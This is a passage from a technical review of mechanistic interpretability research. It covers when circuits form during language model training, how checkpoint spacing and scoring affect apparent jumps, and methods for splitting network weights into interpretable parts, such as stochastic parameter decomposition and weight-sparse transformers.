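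The differences between heads make up only a small part of these measurements. A single shared direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. *Embryology of a Language Model* also warns that two-dimensional maps can distort distances, although its main patterns are large enough to appear in the original numbers. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 clusters of tokens in the larger Pythia-14M, ranging from prepositions to variable names in equations. In a random sample, one theme described more than 90% of the tokens in most clusters.

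It is less clear whether such measurements can show when mechanisms form in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They first used interventions to identify a circuit for closing nested brackets, a skill the model acquired gradually and only partially. They then compared the geometry around each of the model's 144 components with the effect of removing that component.

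Ji and colleagues found that changes in a measure of curvature followed changes in causal effect from one checkpoint to the next, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it provides little evidence of when a particular component took on its role. Another measure, which counts the directions that affect the model's predictions, was more specific to each component but didn't follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed. They also found that the standard way of estimating the learning coefficient moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. At this scale, such estimates may describe points far from the trained network.

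### A strategy that appears and fades

A language model can also lose a mechanism during training. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and others reported that in-context learning could appear and later disappear. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced this in a two-layer transformer and identified what replaced in-context learning.

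Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another example of one of the characters. Unlike in the earlier experiment, each character had the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the context or store it in its weights. In the long run, the network combined the two strategies, storing each character's label in its weights but able to produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context.

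A test with swapped labels distinguishes the strategies. Suppose X had label 24 and Y had label 25 throughout training. The test shows X with 25 and Y with 24, then requires a label for X. In-context learning gives 25, and the strategy that uses memory gives 24. The network mostly answered from context early in training and from memory by the end. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the balance shifted gradually toward memory.

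Singh and colleagues then combined layers from different points in training. When they replaced every checkpoint's second layer with the one from the final checkpoint, the network still went through nearly the same changes in behaviour, except at the very beginning. When they froze the first layer, the behaviour stopped changing. The heads in the second layer kept almost the same role, while those in the first switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

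Training therefore reused half of the old strategy with a different input, rather than deleting one subroutine and adding another. A program label could change when the answers to the swapped-label test reach 50%, even though nothing happens to the second layer at that point. A label for the second layer alone might not change at all.

Sharing also helped the losing strategy, in-context learning, to appear. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve, it stayed on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training using the memory strategy. That layer might have kept traces of an earlier period of in-context learning. To rule this out, they trained another network on data that only the memory strategy could solve. Its second layer could also support in-context learning, but only if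 they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. After that, it was probably too specialised.

This is some of the most direct evidence for Furman's suggestion that programs with shared structure lie near one another. In-context learning was close to the path towards the final strategy and appeared first because it was faster to learn, but it faded because it was slightly worse at the task. When the example in the context was exactly the same picture as the final one, this disadvantage disappeared and in-context learning persisted. The same change prevented signs of fading in a 12-layer transformer, so the explanation isn't limited to the smallest networks.

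### Scores that create jumps and averages that hide them

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a model. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this objection in 2023, mainly about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Steady improvement can look sudden when an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. For a ten-token answer with independent errors, raising accuracy per token from 80% to 90% to 99% raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 35% to 90%.

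The same concern applies to scores during training. At the end of training, Pythia-1B had 59.5% accuracy on closing brackets in Ji and colleagues' test. But 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which were often legal continuations. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time. Dating the skill by the first score would place it later than dating it by the second.

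The objection is less convincing for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues measured a difference in loss, which has no pass/fail threshold, and the jump remained when they examined how the loss changed across all positions in the text. Clamping also explains why a smooth measure such as loss can fall suddenly.

The window's apparent length depends on the time scale. In Olsson and colleagues' large models, it took up perhaps 1% to 2% of training. In the 3-million-parameter model, the induction circuit formed over two stages that took up 10,500 of the 50,000 steps, or about a fifth.

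An average can also hide real jumps. If a model learns 100 skills suddenly but at evenly spaced times, its average loss falls almost in a straight line. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by dividing up the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they split each change in its loss among directions in parameter space. For a direction b, the contribution between two checkpoints is approximately

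(slope of the loss along b) × (distance moved along b),

plus a correction for curvature. Examples whose loss changes at the same time along the same direction may depend on the same skill.

Researchers trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers, then grouped examples by their loss curves to see whether any group isolated carrying a 1, a natural candidate for a subroutine. When they used ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of the examples in any group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction in parameter space, one group reached 97%. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the same method found groups of examples that shared grammatical constructions. For some of these groups, the loss along a direction changed suddenly while the ordinary loss was smooth.

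Kangaslahti and colleagues infer that a model usually either knows a concept or doesn't, "with little middle ground". Their individual curves are stronger evidence for this than their count of hidden breakthroughs. The count relies on the moment when a curve's change accelerates most, which even a gradual curve has. In the addition model, 35.5% of the groups had a breakthrough after the average loss levelled off. This shows that learning continued without appearing in the average loss, but it doesn't show how abrupt that learning was.

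### Changes between checkpoints

Kangaslahti and colleagues could measure the addition model every 20 steps, but developers of larger models release far fewer checkpoints. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, from random initialization to 300 billion tokens of training. After a dense early series, the checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so only one or two fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

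Checkpoints of OLMo-2, a more recent family of open models, often start after that window. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined 45 checkpoints between 84 billion and 3.9 trillion training tokens. Retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from earlier in a long text, appeared abruptly. But the checkpoints were about 86 billion tokens apart on average, so growth over tens of billions of tokens would look like a jump. The paper uses "phase-transition-like" only as a description, and the result comes from a single training run.

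Widely spaced checkpoints can still show the order in which abilities appear. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on prompts that contained labels. Both could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the smaller model learned to withhold a label when none was repeated. The last ability to appear in the larger model was retrieving a label by its class, which it could do by 630 billion tokens and the smaller model never learned. Copying came before the other two abilities, but the checkpoints don't show when it began, and they place the start of withholding in the smaller model only within a range of more than 500 billion tokens.

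Missing checkpoints can also change how a model appears to develop. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked features in the final layer of language models, which turns internal values into predictions. In Pythia-1B, many features peaked early and then faded, but few did in OLMo-2-7B, whose available checkpoints start at step 150. When the Pythia analysis was repeated without the checkpoints before step 256, the early-fading features disappeared there too, and 91% of features seemed to peak at the first remaining checkpoint and never lose more than half their strength.

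Even with more checkpoints, ablation can show when a component formed only if removing it has a measurable effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. In the first 32 billion tokens, 44% to 67% of a circuit's components recurred across examples of the same task, and this share later fell. But accuracy on three of the tasks, including addition, stayed near chance for most of training. Removing a component could hardly make performance on those tasks worse, so the tests couldn't distinguish a component that was missing from one that had formed but didn't yet improve the answers.

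## Splitting a trained network's weights into parts

Ablation tests usually remove parts that the architecture marks out, such as neurons or attention heads, but a mechanism need not follow those divisions.

Early tests of modularity sorted a network's existing neurons and weights into parts. In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for groups of neurons connected strongly within each group and weakly between groups. Trained networks usually divided into such groups more cleanly than untrained ones, though the connections alone aren't enough to determine what a group does. In the same year, Róbert Csordás and colleagues learned masks to identify which weights perform which task, as Lepori and colleagues later did for "inside" and "contact". Their networks often failed to reuse the same weights for a repeated task, even when they could have.

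In 2025, Eric Michaud and colleagues reported that a model's skills often aren't confined to any set of neurons that pruning could isolate. Perhaps these skills have no separate mechanisms, or perhaps they do and neurons are the wrong units for finding them. Researchers use parameter decomposition to explore the second possibility. They look for parameter components, vectors in parameter space that add up to the network's weights.

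### A small matrix in two pieces

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for a good decomposition. The components should sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. The parts of those weights that store the fact form a single vector in parameter space. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and only then.

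Suppose a layer receives two numbers, a and b, and returns 3a + b and a + 3b. With a semicolon between rows, its weight matrix splits as follows:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

Both matrices on the right have rank one, so only one number passes through each. The "sum" piece computes a + b and writes twice that value to each output. The "difference" piece computes a − b and writes it to one output and its negative to the other.

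If the data contain only pairs of equal numbers and pairs of opposite numbers, each input needs just one piece. For (1, 1), the sum piece gives (4, 4) and the difference piece gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), the sum piece gives (0, 0) and the difference piece gives (2, −2).

Splitting the matrix by columns, into [3 0; 1 0] and [0 1; 0 3], also gives two rank-one pieces that sum to the original matrix. But the layer then needs both pieces for the input (1, 1), with one contributing (3, 1) and the other (1, 3). If the data contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split would be the one that needs a single piece per input. The best decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

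### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps only the top few components and adjusts them until their sum reproduces the network's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. The first was the toy model of superposition, where each component held one feature. The second computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers.

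*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three obstacles to using this method on larger models: every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, the results are sensitive to the number of components kept, and gradients can be poor estimates of causal importance. The paper's replacement method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later group into full components. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so mechanisms can outnumber neurons.

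A trained function predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength. Training keeps the output close to the original and penalises high values of g. This method also recovered the mechanisms of the earlier toy networks and succeeded on two harder ones.

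Deleting all the unimportant components at once would be a weaker test. Two components that cancel each other could be deleted together without any effect, even if deleting either one alone would change the output. A decomposition could also pass by using a separate component for each training example and marking it important only for that example. It would reproduce every output like a lookup table but reveal nothing about the network. Such a decomposition fails when the unimportant components are left at arbitrary strengths, because they interfere with one another.

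Random strengths can still miss rare failures. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. At full strength they cancel, and random strengths typically leave a shift of about 0.3. Deleting only those that push downwards leaves a shift of 5. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging strengths. They also penalised subcomponents that are important too often, since a single rank-one matrix can hold two unrelated mechanisms.

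### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at each token, or about 2% of those in use. They did not decompose the embeddings, which convert tokens to internal values and back.

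The table compares versions of the model. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as each version.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
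| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The differences in loss are small, but small differences matter late in training. Keeping only the subcomponents with any importance gives a model about as good as the original was 12% of the way through training. These subcomponents therefore capture much of the original model's behaviour but miss many of its later refinements.

The adversary did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output drastically.

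Bushnaq and colleagues want decompositions to be more robust, but they don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack. A network that packs many mechanisms into few neurons has small interference effects that normally cancel, and an unrestricted adversary could make them add up, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. In evaluation, they made the adversary use the same strengths across a whole batch of texts so that it couldn't tailor its attack to one text. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it should at least cover the ablations researchers are likely to perform.

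They also compared their method with transcoders, which are wide networks trained to imitate a model's neuron layers while activating only a few units at a time. When each method was trained with its usual objective, parameter decomposition lost less performance for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. The best transcoders then raised the loss by about 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

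But those transcoders worked well only under their training conditions. Some were trained on the original model's internal values, and when they instead received values containing errors from transcoders in earlier layers, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. With parameter decomposition, the loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to suit one test setup, while the subcomponents stayed closer to the model's own computation.

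Larger transcoders also tend to divide a broad feature into narrower ones. Parameter decomposition did not do this when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The figure of 10,000 came from a different way of counting. This is some of the best evidence that the model, rather than the researchers' settings, determines the size of the parts.

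### Mechanisms spread over several heads

One of the six attention heads in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues instead traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both with weights in several heads. Deleting the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Deleting any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on attention to recent tokens.

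The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some connecting words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A single subcomponent can therefore contribute to two functions, and the pair is closer to a subroutine than either subcomponent alone.

Another query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is", because it affects attention only when there is a matching key. Most of its weight lies in one attention head and some in another. The mechanism is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

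### The princess and the bracket

To follow a computation through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for one prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" with everything else deleted. The circuit grew to 150 subcomponents when the prediction also had to hold under random and adversarial strengths.

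| Treatment of everything outside the circuit | "her" with 6 pieces | "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit predicts "her" more confidently than the original model, which is a warning sign. It contains one pathway that carries gender information from "princess" to "lost" and another that predicts a pronoun after the verb. It leaves out the computations that favour other words and whatever normally limits those computations. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much earlier circuit research, since most of it doesn't use adversarial tests.

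The model predicts "his" after "The prince lost", and the larger circuit for this prediction has 160 subcomponents. It shares 95 of them, at the same positions, with the princess circuit, including those that predict a pronoun after the verb. It lacks the pieces that carry forward the information that the subject is female. When the model ran the princess sentence with only the six main pieces from the prince circuit, it predicted "his". Deleting one subcomponent of the gender pathway from the full model also changed its top prediction for the princess from "her" to "his". The masculine pronoun therefore seems to be a default that an additional mechanism can override, much as a program might call an optional subroutine.

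The team also studied how the model predicts the closing bracket in "< u , v >", to which it assigns a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer brings information about the open bracket to "v". That information helps trigger a query in the third layer for an opening bracket. Deleting the third layer's attention output at "v" cut the probability of ">" to 0.02 but raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model could still predict a closing bracket but not the right kind.

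This circuit had 158 subcomponents, or 14 without the adversarial requirement. Testing the circuit only by deleting everything outside it would also have hidden the importance of the second layer's attention output. Removing that output from the larger circuit left the probability near 1 under this test but reduced it to 0.021 under adversarial strengths.

These circuits show which pieces influence which others on particular sentences. They don't specify how each piece combines its inputs, so nobody could run them as programs without the original model.

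### Editing one piece by hand

If a subcomponent performs one function, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly respond to colons elsewhere. They edited one of these subcomponents so that its output promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

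Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. They say they chose emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them. The edit shows that some pieces are specialised enough to change on their own, but not how common such pieces are.

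### Repeated runs find different pieces

If a network has one true set of parts, decompositions from different random starting points should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The average was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read, 0.48 for those they write, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents, where both directions have to match. That last average was 0.01 before training, so the agreement is weak but not accidental. Transcoders trained one layer at a time reached 0.81.

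Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions. This would fit the finding that small networks allow many valid explanations. Alternatively, a unique decomposition may exist that the method doesn't reliably find.

Larger models have proved harder to decompose. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. A judge model was given four texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. On the 67-million-parameter model, subcomponents had scored about as well as transcoders on a similar test.

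Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% on the same matrix. It ties each weight component to a feature in the model's internal values and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output. Cao and colleagues left out the penalties for failing under ablation, which had mixed or negative effects. The resulting components are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think the supposedly unused ones can be safely removed in any combination.

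### Noise that separates mechanisms

Another approach is to train networks so that separate parts are easier to find. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. An ideal modular solution would have four channels that never mix, but ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs and then separated them again.

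Adding noise during training changed this, provided that more active units received more noise. For noise of strength σ in a hidden layer, the average extra squared error at the next layer is

σ² × the sum of (outgoing weight)² × |activity|^α,

taken over all outgoing connections. The exponent α determines how quickly the noise grows with activity. At α = 0, every unit gets the same amount of noise and the formula reduces to an ordinary penalty on large weights. Mixing the channels costs nothing extra under that penalty, and no modules formed. At α = 1 and α = 2, the networks developed four separate channels.

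Noise helps because it upsets the cancellation that a mixed network relies on. In such a network, the first output may contain contributions from the other three inputs that add up to exactly zero. A modular network has no such contributions to cancel. Using the formula directly as a penalty, without adding noise, also produced modules. When the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network combined them in its first layer and kept the channels separate afterwards. When the task required combining them after the functions, the network did so in its last layer.

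In small networks, stronger noise made the modules clearer but increased the error on new data. Modules formed only with enough examples, and the number needed grew exponentially with the number of functions. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples that are close together in every dimension. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D·m^D, where D is the number of functions and m is the number of examples needed for one. If m is 10, going from two functions to four multiplies the number of examples needed by 200.

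### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This makes it easier to define a program as a list of parts and connections, because nobody has to judge which small weights count as absent.

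They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Replacing everything outside a circuit with its average value preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit badly damaged it.

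The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and long lists did make the model close too few brackets.

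These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser made its circuits easier to understand but reduced its ability. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some concepts also remained spread over several neurons that had other functions.

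*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the weights of existing dense models into sparse pieces to avoid having to train a sparse model.

### Does training create the modules or reveal them?

A network with modular wiring may have acquired new mechanisms, or it may have the same mechanisms as an ordinary network in a more readable form. We can't always tell which from the wiring alone. In the small matrix example, both outputs depend on both inputs, yet the sum and difference pieces work separately. A penalty that gave each piece its own neuron would make this existing separation visible.

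Qian and colleagues seem to have created modular structure rather than found it. Their method differs in that it used noise and penalties to discourage computations that mix irrelevant inputs and then cancel them. With enough training data, the resulting networks also handled noise better.

The evidence on sparse language models is mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. Sparse training may create simpler mechanisms. But dense models might also run the same mechanisms spread over many more weights, which would make individual weights hard to explain and small circuits hard to find.

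Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that these models may average over brackets as the sparse model does. Gao and colleagues then trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with simple translators, called bridges, between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. However, training had pushed the two models to correspond, so the match doesn't show that an independently trained sparse model would learn the same mechanisms as the dense model. Gao and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

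### Parts that can have any strength

Parameter decomposition supports the idea that trained networks contain something like subroutines, because some pieces are specialised, deleting those pieces has specific effects, and most pieces are unnecessary at any given token. This doesn't imply that parameter space has boundaries between programs, since a component can be present at any strength.

In the six-weight network, the weights into and out of the second hidden unit form one component. Multiplying this component by t scales both the incoming and outgoing weights by t, so it scales the comparison's contribution by t². For the inputs 3 and 5, the output is 3 + 2t². The decomposition therefore gives a natural path for removing the comparison, but as on Furman's path, the only exact boundary between having the comparison and lacking it is at t = 0.

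A subcomponent's importance is also a matter of degree. In the language model, raising the cutoff for keeping subcomponents removed more of them and increased the loss slightly, but no cutoff stood out as correct. Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the cutoff with a range of descriptions of a computation, from short to long. A short description would list only the most influential subcomponents, and longer ones would add weaker subcomponents until they recovered the model's full performance.

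They also suggest expressing each training update in terms of subcomponents, to show which existing ones it strengthens or weakens and whether it adds something new. This could help show when a subroutine forms, without knowing the finished algorithm in advance. But it would require recognising the same subcomponent at different points in training, and currently even two decompositions of the same fixed network match only loosely.
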